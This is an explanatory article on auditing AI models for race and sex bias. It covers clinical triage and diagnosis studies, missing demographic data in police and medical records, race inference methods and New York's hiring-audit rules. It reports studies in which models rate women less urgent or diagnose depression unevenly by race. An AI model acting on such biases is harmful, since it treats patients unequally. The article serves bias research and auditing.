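
For their triage audit, Young and Matthews used records of real visits to a Boston emergency department to make 9,346 pairs of case descriptions that differed only in the patient's gender and an invented first name. They asked five models to rate the urgency of each case on a five-level scale. The two ratings differed in 9.9% to 43.8% of pairs, depending on the model.

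The model with the most changes was not the one with the clearest bias. For two of the models, the published figures allow this breakdown:

| | Nemotron-3-Super | Gemini-3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with different ratings | 43.8% | 11.7% |
| Woman rated less urgent | 21.0% | 6.7% |
| Man rated less urgent | 22.8% | 5.0% |
| Net difference | 1.8 points against men | 1.7 points against women |

Nemotron changed its rating almost four times as often as Gemini, but most of its changes cancelled out. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed the clearest direction, rating the woman less urgent 2.15 times as often as it rated the man less urgent (95% confidence interval 1.90 to 2.44).

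Gemini changed only 0.4% of its ratings when the team repeated the same prompt, so random variation alone does not explain its changes. When the team removed the patient's name, age and gender, Gemini gave different ratings to 0.5% of pairs, about the same as random variation would produce.

To test whether the bias depended on the name, the team also changed the gender but kept the name. DeepSeek still rated women less urgent 1.57 times as often as men. Gemini's ratio fell to 1.00, so its bias against women appeared only when the name and gender changed together. DeepSeek's result is therefore stronger evidence of unequal treatment by gender.

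Swapping a patient's gender tended to change DeepSeek's rating in one direction, but the relationship between its ratings and actual hospital admissions was nearly the same for women and men. An audit of real cases could therefore have missed the bias.

A model's ratings can also change often with almost no difference between groups. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* started with 352 children's emergency cases that gave no demographic information, then added one line of context to each. The table shows how the ratings of one model, Qwen2.5-7B, changed from the original version.

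| Race added | Rating changed | Less urgent | More urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 15.9% | 8.8% | 7.1% |
| Black | 19.0% | 10.5% | 8.5% |
| Hispanic | 15.6% | 6.8% | 8.8% |
| Asian | 17.9% | 10.2% | 7.7% |

This model gave identical answers in five repeated runs, so the added line must have caused the changes. Adding "Black" changed 19.0% of ratings, and adding "White" changed nearly as many. The net shift towards a less urgent rating was also similar, at 2.0 points for Black children and 1.7 for White children. An auditor who compared only the "Black" version with the original would miss this similarity and might conclude that the model was biased against Black children.

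This looks more like an effect of mentioning race at all than of treating the named groups differently. It may not be specific to race, since adding a line saying the patient spoke English also changed 19.0% of ratings.

### The largest race gaps

McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, report much larger differences between named groups. They wrote 1,152 descriptions of patients, each with a header giving the patient's race, gender, age, income level, English proficiency and whether they lived in a city. Half described clear cases of anorexia, while the rest could also suggest depression or another condition. Ten models from five developers, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, each gave one diagnosis per patient.

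In the clear cases, the models diagnosed anorexia almost every time, so these cases could not show a difference by race. In the ambiguous cases, they diagnosed depression in 24.8% of White patients, 62% of Black patients and 71% of Latine patients. All ten models had higher odds of diagnosing depression in Black patients than in White patients.

The study's abstract describes Black patients as "over 6 times more likely" to receive the diagnosis, but that figure is an odds ratio. Their diagnosis rate was 2.5 times as high.

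Random variation cannot explain a gap of 37 points. When the team gave eight of the models 192 of the descriptions at two temperature settings, 97.5% of the diagnoses matched. Half of those descriptions were clear cases, so even if every mismatch was in an ambiguous case, only about 5% of the diagnoses in ambiguous cases would have changed.

The gap also doesn't come from a single writing style, because the team used three styles in equal numbers and any one of them could have contributed at most 33 points.

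However, the overall gap in depression diagnoses between Black and White patients comes entirely from women. White women received no depression diagnoses in 720 responses to ambiguous cases. Since the average for White patients was 24.8%, the models must have diagnosed depression in about half of the White men. Among men, Black patients had about half the odds of a depression diagnosis that White patients had (odds ratio 0.48).

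McCalla and colleagues suggest that the models responded to stereotypes about particular combinations of race and gender. This is possible, but it would be surprising for ten models from five developers to diagnose depression in about half of White men and never in White women. Some of the results also don't fit familiar stereotypes. The team describes the typical clinical picture of anorexia as a thin, White, affluent girl, but the models diagnosed it more often in men (29.8%) than in women (17.5%).

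Another possibility is that the clinical descriptions differed between some of the groups. The team says that matched texts were identical apart from the header. It has published all the texts, so other researchers can check this by comparing those for White women with those for White men. This study found the largest race gaps of the audits discussed here, but until someone makes that comparison, those gaps are not the most reliable.

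### Race effects that depend on the model or prompt

*Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by the triage team, gave models real emergency cases in 12 versions, covering six races and two sexes. The table shows some of the average ratings, on a scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent). The last column shows whether the ratings differed significantly across all six races.

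| Model and prompt | White men | Black men | White women | Black women | Race effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, direct answer | 3.10 | 2.71 | 3.00 | 2.52 | Yes |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, step-by-step reasoning | 3.05 | 3.08 | 3.09 | 3.02 | No |
| GPT-4o-mini, direct answer | 3.05 | 2.58 | 2.75 | 2.58 | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 70B, direct answer | 2.52 | 2.47 | 2.51 | 2.48 | Yes |
| o3-mini | 2.86 | 2.88 | 2.88 | 2.87 | No |

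When Claude 3 Sonnet answered directly, it rated Black women almost half a level more urgent than White women. When the prompt asked it to reason step by step, the gap nearly disappeared, and among men it reversed slightly. The direct-answer result therefore depends on the prompt, but it still matters to anyone who uses the model that way.

Llama's race effect was statistically significant but tiny. The largest difference between any two of its 12 groups was 0.06 of a level.

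Step-by-step reasoning does not reliably correct unequal treatment. Lee and colleagues still found a significant race effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini with step-by-step reasoning. In Young and Matthews's triage audit, step-by-step reasoning increased the number of changed ratings in four of the five models and reduced agreement with the human ratings in all five.

### Audits that found little or no effect

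Young and Matthews's pain audit is strong evidence that race gaps are not universal. In their second study, they collected 58,080 responses in November 2026 from 17 models in 24 configurations, which varied in settings such as whether the model reasoned before answering. The models rated each patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decided whether to recommend an opioid.

None of the 1,386 comparisons with a White man was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons across the whole study. Six were significant under a less strict correction within each model, and in all six the model rated a Black patient's pain higher or offered a Black patient an opioid more often. The largest difference in opioid offers came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning turned on, which offered opioids to Black men 10.3 percentage points more often than to White men.

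The audit rules out large differences more convincingly for pain ratings than for opioid offers. On the 50 main cases, it showed that 237 of 238 differences in pain ratings were smaller than a quarter of a point. For opioid offers, it could show that the difference was smaller than five percentage points in only 170 of 238 comparisons. It could easily have missed an effect of two or three percentage points, like the one in Boston.

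The choice of model mattered much more than the patient's race or sex. Depending on the model, between 6% and 93% of responses recommended the high opioid dose for the same White male patients.

The first study also shows how the effect of a single name can look like a group effect. When names indicated the patients' race and sex, Google's Gemma 3 seemed to rate White men's pain slightly lower than every other group's. The study used two names for White men, and almost all of the difference came from one of them, Greg Baker. On average, the other groups' ratings were 0.13 points higher than Greg Baker's but only 0.01 points higher than Todd Walsh's. These differences are small, and the researchers did not test them formally, but an audit that used only Greg Baker might have reported a bias against White men.

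In *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology*, Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues (2026) reach a more critical conclusion from weaker evidence. They wrote eight versions of each of 286 published radiology cases, one for every combination of four races and two sexes. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash diagnosed each version three times with each of three prompts, both from a written description of the images and from the images themselves, producing 123,552 responses.

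The team compared how often the diagnoses were correct. Of 216 comparisons between races, 10 were significant at the 5% level. If race had no effect, chance alone would produce about 11. For sex, 4 of 72 comparisons were significant, and chance would produce about 4.

Horiuchi and colleagues conclude that the models showed racial and sex bias. They chose not to correct for multiple comparisons because the study was exploratory and they did not want to miss real differences. But the smallest p-value they report is 0.02, so no result would survive a standard correction for 216 comparisons.

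Their other main conclusion is that step-by-step reasoning may reduce bias, since it produced no significant differences while the basic prompt produced ten. This is also uncertain, because those ten may have been due to chance. Six of them came from one condition, in which the models diagnosed female patients from images, and none of those six remained significant with either of the other prompts.

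Despite the negative results, models may still treat groups unequally in some tasks. The eating-disorder study found race gaps only in ambiguous cases, so an audit made up mostly of clear cases could miss a real effect.

### Comparing every group with an unspecified version

The best-known audit in this area, *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), also used cases with no group label as its reference. The first version of the study began with 500 emergency cases without social or demographic identifiers, then added group labels, such as Black, transgender, homeless or high-income, to make 23 more versions of each case. Nine models answered four questions about all 24 versions, giving 432,000 responses.

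The final paper, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, covered 1,000 cases in 32 versions each and over 1.7 million model outputs. According to Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025), the team compared the models' answers with physicians' judgements and with each model's own answers when the case had no identifiers. The team found that models more often recommended urgent care, invasive treatment or mental health assessments for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+.

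*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (Tzortzatou Nanopoulou, 2026) reports that models recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups six to seven times as often as the cases warranted. The main patterns remained after correction for multiple comparisons.

These results show that adding certain labels changes a model's recommendations, but most do not directly compare named groups with each other. In the 2024 version of their study, Omar and colleagues tested each group against the unspecified version. Their bias score was the size of the difference, regardless of direction. If one group were three points above the unspecified version and another three below, both would have a bias score of three, although they were six points apart. This method would show bias for all four races in Llama 70B's homelessness result in Boston.

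The clearest evidence of unequal treatment in the 2024 version concerns income. Across all nine models, labelling a patient as high-income increased the number of advanced tests, such as CT scans, while labelling the patient as low-income reduced it. If the models were simply reacting to any mention of income, both labels should have shifted testing in the same direction.

The race effects on urgency were much smaller. Labelling a patient as Black or Native American raised the average urgency score by less than two points on a 100-point scale. Labelling a patient as White produced no significant increase, but that alone doesn't show that models treated Black and White patients differently.

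*Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness* (Tessler, Omar and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design, testing 12 models and comparing each of 33 patient descriptions with a neutral version. The largest differences were again in mental health referrals.

### Is it discrimination to treat unspecified cases differently?

One argument is that a gap between unspecified and named cases is harmless because it doesn't single out any group. A widely used definition, which Young and Matthews adopt in their triage audit, counts a decision as fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group. Model A in the first table meets this standard for Black and White men, because changing a man's race from Black to White doesn't change his chance of a homelessness label. "Unknown" doesn't count as a different group under this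 definition, because a man has a race whether or not the officer wrote it down.

The opposing argument is that the unspecified cases are also about people, including some who declined to state their race or sex. Model A is more likely to label the man on the bench as homeless if the officer leaves out his race than if the officer records it, although the omission is not evidence of where he sleeps.

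Lee and colleagues' definition of fairness could support either view. It requires a model to give the same answer for any two demographic profiles when the clinical facts are the same. Whether Model A breaks this rule depends on whether a blank counts as a profile. Their study doesn't settle this because they tested only profiles that stated both race and sex.

People who decline to state their race have a particular reason to object to Model A, because their choice affects its decision when it should not. If a homelessness label leads to more police attention, people who withhold their race are more likely to draw that attention. If the label leads to help, people who state their race are less likely to get it.

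The total effect may still be small. If 5% of 10,000 records do not state a race and the model flags those records three percentage points more often, there will be about 15 extra flags. The same gap for a named group that made up 30% of the records would produce 90. But each person in the smaller category is affected just as much, and if race is missing more often for some groups, the extra flags will also fall more heavily on those groups.

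Sometimes a model has a good reason to treat an unspecified case differently. If a patient has abdominal pain and the record omits sex, the model cannot rule out pregnancy and might reasonably recommend a test it would not recommend for a man.

A gap between unspecified and named cases therefore does not by itself show racial discrimination, but it can still be unfair to the people whose information is missing. Removing race from every note would end the unequal treatment by making every case unspecified. With Model A, it would also raise the homelessness rate from 37% to 40% for people whose race was previously stated.

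## What changes when race or sex is missing from real records?

In a counterfactual test, the note that omits race describes the same man in the same situation as the notes that state it. In police files, missing records (real cases whose race or sex field is blank or marked "unknown") describe different people from the complete records. The person may have walked off before the officer could ask anything, or the officer may have written the note in a hurry. If homelessness is more common among missing records, a model should label a larger share of them positive.

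In this invented example, a gap appears even though the model works equally well on both kinds of record. On each kind, it flags 90% of people who are homeless and wrongly flags 5% of people who are not.

| | Race recorded | Race missing |
|---|---|---|
| Share who are homeless | 10% | 16% |
| Correct flags, as a share of all records | 9.0% | 14.4% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all records | 4.5% | 4.2% |
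| **Positive rate** | **13.5%** | **18.6%** |

The 5.1-point gap is larger than any of Llama 70B's homelessness effects in Boston, but it comes entirely from differences between the people, not from the model. If the auditor had correct labels, comparing error rates would show this.

Records that don't state race or sex can also differ in length. A long note is more likely than a two-line one to contain evidence a model can use, such as the phrase "no fixed address". If the race field is blank but the narrative names a race, the model still has that information, so the label it assigns can't be used to measure how it responds when race is missing.

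Patients whose race is missing from medical records can differ greatly from those whose race is recorded. Gosciak, Balagopalan and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?*, studied 5.3 million adult patients of American primary care practices. For 3.9 million of them, race reached the database late. These patients were almost three years older on average than the rest, made more visits and were over ten percentage points more likely to have had a common blood test for diabetes. They also had higher rates of all six health outcomes in the study, including diabetes and depression, so an accurate model looking for diabetes would have flagged patients of unknown race more often.

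### Why is the field blank?

Statisticians distinguish three mechanisms by which data go missing. In a police file, they might look like this:

- **Missing completely at random:** A software fault deletes the race field from one record in ten. The blanks have nothing to do with the person or the incident.
- **Missing at random:** Officers on the night shift skip the field more often, but within each shift they skip it equally often for every race and every kind of case. Despite the name, the blanks follow a pattern. The pattern depends only on something the record still contains, here the shift.
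- **Missing not at random:** On the same shift and in the same kind of case, officers record race more often for Black people than for White people. Whether the value is missing depends on the value itself.

Suppose night-shift records leave race blank more often and also involve more homeless people. If the auditor uses only records with a stated race, day shifts count for too much and the positive rate for every race comes out too low. The auditor can correct this by giving extra weight to the night records that state race, so they stand in for the blank ones.

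A comparison between groups can still be accurate when data are missing not at random. Suppose officers record race for 90% of Black people and 50% of White people but otherwise skip the field haphazardly. Black people are then overrepresented among the records that state race, but the positive rate for each race is right because the White people whose race is recorded are still typical of White people in general. The rates are wrong when people whose race is left out differ from those of the same race whose race is recorded, for example if officers mostly skip the field for White people they find asleep.

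Researchers cannot tell from a file alone whether its values are missing at random, because they would need the missing values to check. Gosciak and colleagues could compare the two sets of patients only because race was eventually recorded. They had to exclude about 900,000 patients whose race was never recorded or whose entry their software could not interpret.

### How unequal omission becomes a gap between groups

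Now suppose that the model does respond to the omission, whether through a mention effect or for another reason. It flags 37% of cases that state race and 40% of cases that do not, whoever the person is. Officers state race in 90% of their reports about group A and 50% of their reports about group B. The positive rates are:

- **Group A:** 0.9 × 37% + 0.1 × 40% = 37.3%
- **Group B:** 0.5 × 37% + 0.5 × 40% = 38.5%

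The model treats the two named groups identically, but it flags people in group B 1.2 points more often. In general:

rate_B − rate_A = (s_A − s_B) × (u − p)

- **s_A and s_B** are the shares of each group's records that state race.
- **u** is the positive rate when race is not stated.
- **p** is the positive rate when it is.

Here the formula gives a gap of 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 points. An ordinary audit of real cases would miss it because the records don't show which group the "unknown" people belong to. The audit would report 37% for group A, 37% for group B and perhaps 40% for "unknown".

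The gap between groups cannot exceed the gap between unstated and stated cases, and is usually much smaller. Llama 70B's homelessness effects are 2.07 to 3.44 points, so even a 40-point difference in how often officers state race would produce a gap between groups of 0.8 to 1.4 points.

Omission can also hide unequal treatment. Suppose the model flags 39% of group A's records and 37% of group B's when the group is stated, and 40% of records from either group when it is not. If the group is missing from 10% of group A's records and half of group B's, the overall rates are 39.1% and 38.5%. The gap shrinks from 2 points to 0.6 because more of group B's records are unstated, and the model flags unstated records at the highest rate.

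### Whose race goes unstated?

The formula matters only if writers leave race out more often for some groups than for others. In *The Police as Gatekeepers of Information*, Elshehawy, Frey and colleagues (2025) found that politics can affect whether police mention a suspect's origin. They used GPT-4o to find references to a suspect's foreign nationality or non-German ethnicity in about one million press releases from local German police stations. The share of releases with such a reference jumped after the sexual assaults in Cologne on New Year's Eve 2015 and stayed higher for about a year. It also rose by about three percentage points, or 32% of its average level, in the days before state elections. This pre-election rise was largest where immigration was prominent in the campaign.

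Press officers told the team that critics may accuse them of bias if they state a suspect's nationality and of a cover-up if they leave it out. The police also choose which incidents to publicise, and they issue press releases about fewer than 2% of recorded offences. Part of the rise could therefore come from publicising more cases with foreign suspects. Both choices change the mix of people in the releases that state no origin, for reasons other than crime.

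The effect on a classifier's overall results would be tiny. If naming a suspect's origin lowered the positive rate by three points, and three more releases in every hundred named it, the overall rate would fall by 0.09 of a point. But the change would affect only foreign and minority suspects. Officers write field notes for a different audience, so the same pressure may not affect notes like Boston's.

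In the patient data, race was missing more often for the majority group. The figures from Gosciak and colleagues imply that race was recorded late for about 75% of White patients and 67% of Hispanic patients. If a model flagged patients of unknown race three percentage points more often than other patients, then by the formula it would flag White patients about 0.2 points more often than Hispanic patients.

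Much of the delay seems to have come from record-keeping, because it varied with a practice's software and with how the practice sent its data to the registry. Reluctance to state race probably played a small part, since the share of White patients was similar among those who first declined or had "unknown" on file and among everyone else. An auditor therefore cannot assume that records with race missing mostly belong to minorities.

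Language models can also omit some racial groups more often than others when asked to infer race. In *Who Gets Counted?*, Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) gave three models the names of 17,998 North Carolina voters who had reported being White, Black, Hispanic or Asian. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled only half of them. It refused to answer for about 21% of voters and answered "Unknown" for most of the others it left unlabelled.

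For the voters whose race Haiku labelled, Haiku was right 89.3% of the time and pyethnicity, a neural network trained on voter files, was right 90.0% of the time. Pyethnicity's accuracy across all voters was lower, at 78.5%, because it also labelled the difficult names that Haiku skipped.

Haiku answered "Unknown" for half of the voters, and disproportionately for older Black voters, so the Black voters it did label were younger on average than Black voters overall. The true age gap between White and Black voters was 4.3 years, and Haiku's labels overstated it by 6.0 years. Pipal and colleagues could remove the error caused by skipped voters by filling in the blanks with another tool's labels, but the error caused by wrong labels remained.

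The other two models skipped fewer voters and made more mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled 90.7% of voters and was right for 78.6% of those, while the small open model Qwen 2.5 7B labelled 95.6% and was right for 73.5% of those. When asked to infer gender from Chinese names in Latin letters, many of them ambiguous, Gemini answered "Unknown" for 71.6% of the names and Haiku for 91.8%. The size of an "unknown" category produced this way depends heavily on which model an auditor uses.

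### Dropping the missing records

The simplest way to handle missing race data is to leave out everyone whose race is missing. Gosciak and colleagues reconstructed what an auditor would have seen by doing this. They took 1.8 million patients from the first quarter of 2018, when the database had race for only 59% of them, and recalculated each group's health outcomes as the missing entries were added. Each patient's outcomes stayed fixed, so any change in a group's results came from the race data that had been missing.

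The first estimate of the share of Hispanic patients who had the diabetes blood test was 5.6 percentage points too low. The estimates for the other groups were also too low, by 3.6 to 5.3 points, so comparing groups cancelled out much of the error. The average error was 4.8 points for the groups' rates and 1.3 points for the gaps between them.

The errors could change the conclusion at a local level. In Arkansas, the incomplete figures showed almost no difference in high blood pressure between Hispanic patients and Asian and Pacific Islander patients, but the complete figures showed a gap of more than five points. For individual practices, 13% of the estimates were wrong by more than ten points. A police force that audits one district or one month of notes would have the same problem with small numbers.

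### Treating "unknown" as a group

An auditor can instead keep records with missing race or sex as a separate category. This shows how the model labels those people, but the blank field may be all they have in common. The share of the same 2018 patients listed as "unknown" fell from 41% to 0.15% in three years.

The method, which epidemiologists call the missing-indicator method, causes a more serious problem when the auditor wants to adjust for race, because it can create a difference where none exists. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model flags more people in one police district than in another, after adjusting for race. In both districts, the model flags 40% of Black people and 30% of White people. Black people make up 80% of the people police stop in the North district and 20% in the South. A software fault then deletes race from a random half of the records, without affecting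 the model's labels.

| Race in the record | North | South | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| White | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Unknown | 38% | 32% | 6 points |

The last row compares a mostly Black group with a mostly White one, so it contains the racial difference the auditor was trying to remove. Because half of all records are in that row, the average difference between districts is three points instead of the correct zero. This happens even though race is missing completely at random. Dropping the records with missing race would have given the right answer here.

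### Guessing race from names and addresses

A third approach is to estimate each person's race. American law bars credit card companies and car lenders from requiring applicants to state their race, but they must show that they do not discriminate. Regulators have therefore used Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates race from census data on surnames and where people live. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2019) report in *Fairness Under Unawareness* that BISG estimates supported a $98 million fine against a car lender.

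Take an invented town where 20% of residents are Black and 80% are White. A certain surname belongs to 0.6% of Black residents and 0.2% of White residents, and a certain neighbourhood is home to 10% of Black residents and 5% of White residents. For someone with that name in that neighbourhood, BISG multiplies the figures for each race:

- **Black:** 0.20 × 0.006 × 0.10 = 0.00012
- **White:** 0.80 × 0.002 × 0.05 = 0.00008
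- **Probability that the person is Black:** 0.00012 / (0.00012 + 0.00008) = 60%

The auditor then has to turn probabilities into group rates. One way is to assign each person their most likely race, but this undercounts smaller groups. If each of 100 voters has a 40% chance of being Black and a 60% chance of being white, we would expect about 40 to be Black, but this rule labels all of them white.

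*Addressing discretization-induced bias in demographic prediction* (Dong, Schein and colleagues, 2025) examined the race predictions in a widely used commercial voter file. In North Carolina, the share of voters whom the file labelled Black was 28.2% lower than the share who had reported being Black. Most of the shortfall came from inaccurate probabilities, and the rest came from labelling each voter with their most likely race. Another common rule, labelling only voters whose most likely race has a probability of at least 80%, made the bias worse and left many voters without a label.

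Assigning everyone their most likely race can also exaggerate a disparity, as an example from Chen and colleagues shows. A lender approves all 100 applicants from a rich neighbourhood, where 70 belong to group A and 30 to group B. It rejects all 100 applicants from a poor neighbourhood, where 30 belong to group A and 70 to group B. The true approval rates are 70% for group A and 30% for group B, a gap of 40 points. An auditor who assigns all applicants to the larger group in their neighbourhood would calculate rates of 100% and 0%, a gap of 100 points.

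Weighting avoids the error in this example. If the auditor counts each applicant from the rich neighbourhood as 0.7 of a person in group A and 0.3 of a person in group B, and does the reverse for the poor neighbourhood, the estimate is exactly 40 points. But this works only because the lender treats both groups alike within each neighbourhood. If the lender also favoured group A there, weighting would make the gap look too small, so it tends to miss the unequal treatment that audits are meant to find.

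The errors can be large. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, tested the methods on North Carolina voters whose race was known. Black voters were 54.6 points more likely than White voters to register as Democrats. The most popular existing method estimated a gap of 24.1 points, and the team's own method, BIRDiE, estimated 48.5. In the sample that Pipal and colleagues used, giving each voter a single race understated the same gap by 36% to 65%, depending on the tool, and weighting understated it by 58% to 81%, while BIRDiE was off by about one percentage point.

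BIRDiE assumes that, among people of the same race in the same place, surname is unrelated to the outcome. This assumption is plausible for party registration but less safe for a language model whose input includes people's names, because the name itself might affect the model's output.

Better estimates of each person's race do not always give better estimates of the gaps between racial groups. When Gosciak and colleagues used first names, surnames and addresses to fill in missing race, their estimates of each group's rates became more accurate for all six health outcomes, but their estimates of the gaps improved significantly for only three.

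These methods also work poorly on some police records. Names are blacked out in the public Boston notes, and a person who is homeless may have no address to look up.

### What should an audit disclose?

If no repair is reliable, an audit report can at least show how much race and sex data is missing and how much its conclusions depend on the gaps. Tomar tested this dependence with simulated audits of American census survey data. Each audit compared five ways of training or adjusting a model and recommended one. Hiding some or all of the race and sex labels changed the recommendation in 37.3% of comparisons. But when Tomar kept all the labels and reran the audit with a different random seed, the recommendation changed in 53.8% of comparisons. A reader who saw only the first figure would probably blame the missing labels for instability that the audit already had.

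Each rerun also drew a different sample of people, so a rerun on the same people would probably have changed the recommendation less often. The simulated auditor always had complete labels when measuring the gaps between groups, because the experiment hid labels only from the steps that trained and adjusted the models. The 37.3% therefore leaves out the kind of measurement error that Gosciak and colleagues found.

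Tomar proposes nine items that every fairness audit should report. Three of them bear directly on missing records:

- how often the audit's conclusion changes between reruns with complete labels
- how many records state the person's group and how many do not
- whether labels go missing at random or more often for some groups

The other six items describe the methods the audit compared and the results for combinations of race and sex. An institution could report most of this from data it already has, but it can rarely be sure why labels are missing. The nine items do not include the positive rate for people whose group is unknown, which a reader would need in order to notice a pattern like Boston's.

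### New York's rules for hiring tools

New York City's rule for hiring tools, which implements Local Law 144, excludes people of unknown race or sex from impact ratios, which compare groups' selection rates. The only information employers have to publish about these people is how many there are. DCWP, the agency that enforces the law, says the city added that requirement after public comments on a draft.

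In an example from the rule, *Bias Audit* in the Rules of the City of New York, a hiring tool selected 667 of 1,390 men and 555 of 1,181 women, which gives women an impact ratio of 0.979. The tool also assessed 250 people of unknown sex or race, but the example does not give the number of them it selected.

If an auditor leaves out a category below the 2% threshold, the rule still requires the published summary to give that category's selection rate. It does not require a selection rate for the "unknown" category, even if that category covers most of the applicants.

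Employers in New York City may not use inferred race or sex in a bias audit, according to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a list of questions and answers. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) reports that regulators seemed willing to accept inference for test data, meaning data that do not come from real use of the tool. The ban avoids the errors that come from inferring race or sex from names. But an employer with too little demographic data may use test data instead, and the city sets no standards for such data.

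Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. Some of the audits that used test data had little connection to hiring. One used applicant scores from a random number generator, and another used data in which every group had the same selection rate.

Of the 116 audits, 83% were missing race or sex data for some applicants, and several were missing it for well over half of them. One auditor said tools had "passed" even though race or sex was unknown for the vast majority of the people the tools had assessed.

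To show what the missing applicants could hide, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the lowest and highest selection rates that each group could have had. If x applicants are of unknown group, the extremes are that all of them belong to group a and that the tool selected none of them or all of them:

selected_a / (applied_a + x) ≤ true rate of group a ≤ (selected_a + x) / (applied_a + x)

The team then divided both limits by the published rate of the most selected group. A common rule of thumb in American employment law treats an impact ratio below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination. Most published ratios were above that line, but 70% of them could have been below it, depending on who the missing applicants were. This calculation assumes that all the missing applicants belong to one group, which is unlikely. When the team assumed instead that they were spread across groups in the same proportions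 as the known applicants, the figure fell to 28%.

In the city's example, if all 250 unknown applicants were women, the ratio for women could be anywhere from 0.81 to 1.17. The ratio for Native Americans and Alaska Natives, who had only 41 known applicants, could be anywhere from 0.12 to 1.78.

The employer could narrow these ranges without learning anyone's race or sex, because it already knows whom the tool selected. Suppose the summary also stated that the tool had selected 118 of the 250. In the worst case, all 132 people rejected were women and none of the 118 selected were. If the men's rate is held fixed, as in Gerchick and colleagues' method, the ratio for women would then lie between 0.88 and 1.08, above the 0.8 line.

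## Which tests tell the explanations apart?

People whose race is missing from real files may differ from everyone else in other ways, so an auditor needs altered texts to tell the explanations apart. Eight tests, run in the order below, are enough to do most of this. The early tests show whether there is a gap, and the later ones show where it comes from. The examples concern race, but the same tests work for sex.

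### Is the gap larger than the noise?

The auditor first classifies every version of every note several times without changing anything. If chance produced the gap, it will probably shrink or reverse in a second batch of runs, and labels will change in both directions about equally often. If the gap instead comes from an artefact, missing information or differential treatment, it should keep its direction.

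Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend running the versions in a random, mixed order and recording the time of each run. This matters most for hosted models, which their owners can update without notice. They also recommend measuring the noise floor separately for each decision and for both versions.

Their own pilot, with four medical cases and six decisions per case, shows how easily noise can be mistaken for bias. Describing the patient as a Black woman on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, changed 6 of the 24 decisions. Repeating the original description word for word changed 5. The team later found that it had reworded one prompt for the original version, so the 5 was not a clean baseline.

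The auditor should test the model with the same settings the deployed system uses. At temperature zero, a model always gives its most likely answer, so a race word that moves the chance of a flag from 49% to 51% changes the label every time. The same word would rarely change the label in a system that samples its answers.

### Do the named groups differ from one another?

The auditor first compares the named groups with each other, using the joint test and pairwise comparisons described earlier, and only then compares them with "unspecified". *AgentFairBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that take actions, follows this practice. Its reports use White men as the reference group, but its software also compares every pair of groups.

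Differential treatment predicts a difference between named groups. A mention effect predicts none, and neither does an artefact that affects only the unspecified version.

If a model labels a note the same way whichever race is named, filling in a missing race with a guess cannot change the label. Filling in can therefore produce a gap only if the model labels at least some notes differently depending on the named race, even if those differences cancel out on average.

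### Leaving race out in several ways

The auditor then writes more than one unspecified version of each note:

- **Deletion:** "a male asleep on a bench"
- **The word "unknown":** "a male, race unknown, asleep on a bench"
- **A different phrase:** "a male, race not recorded, asleep on a bench"
- **For sex, neutral pronouns:** "a person asleep on a bench… They had two large bags"
- **For sex, a repeated noun:** "a person asleep on a bench… The person had two large bags"

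If the model reads "unknown" as "unidentified", the gap should appear with that word and shrink with the other wordings. If "they" makes one person look like several, the gap should shrink when the note repeats "the person" instead. If the model responds to the absence of a named race, the gap should appear in every version. If the model reacts to the topic of race, it might also treat "race unknown" like a named race, and deleting the mention of race would then give a larger gap than writing "race unknown".

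Young and Matthews found in their triage audit that whether blinding worked depended on which patient details they removed. When they removed name, age and gender, DeepSeek-V3.1 no longer rated women less urgent more often than it did men. But when they removed only name and gender, it rated women less urgent 1.25 times as often as it did men.

Another check is to split the notes by whether the officer mentioned race in the original. Where the officer did not, only the versions that name a race need editing, so if editing itself raises the rate, the gap should reverse in these notes. An effect of mentioning race should look the same whichever version the officer wrote. Relins and colleagues recorded by hand the race and sex stated in each of their 100 originals, so a reanalysis could split the Boston data this way.

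### Rewording without changing race

If the gap comes from editing, a paraphrase that keeps the facts should shift the rate in the same direction and by about as much as removing race does. If the model instead responds to the missing race, the gap should remain when the auditor paraphrases both versions.

The control edit has to be about as large as the edit it is compared with. Yang and colleagues asked a small Llama model whether patients could manage at home and found that paraphrasing 5% of a text changed 6% of the answers, while paraphrasing 60% changed 14%. Deleting one word from a Boston note of median length changes about 1% of it, so a fair control would be equally small, such as replacing "asleep" with "sleeping".

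Rerunning unchanged texts cannot replace this test. Yang and colleagues re-examined the MedPerturb experiment using 24 combinations of an edit, a decision and a model. In 14 of them, the edit changed answers more than rerunning the unchanged text did, but in 12 of those 14 it did not change them significantly more than a paraphrase of the same size. The team could not distinguish the effect of either swapping or removing the patient's gender from that of paraphrasing.

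Those results don't prove that the edits had no effect. The study used only 100 cases, and a paraphrase can accidentally change the meaning, which raises the baseline and hides real effects.

Counting changed answers can also miss a small shift in one direction. In another experiment by the same team, a model classified biographies as describing a professor or a nurse. Changing the person to a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, but the share of answers that changed was only 0.7 percentage points higher than with a paraphrase. Auditors should therefore record the direction of each change and use the model's probabilities where they are available.

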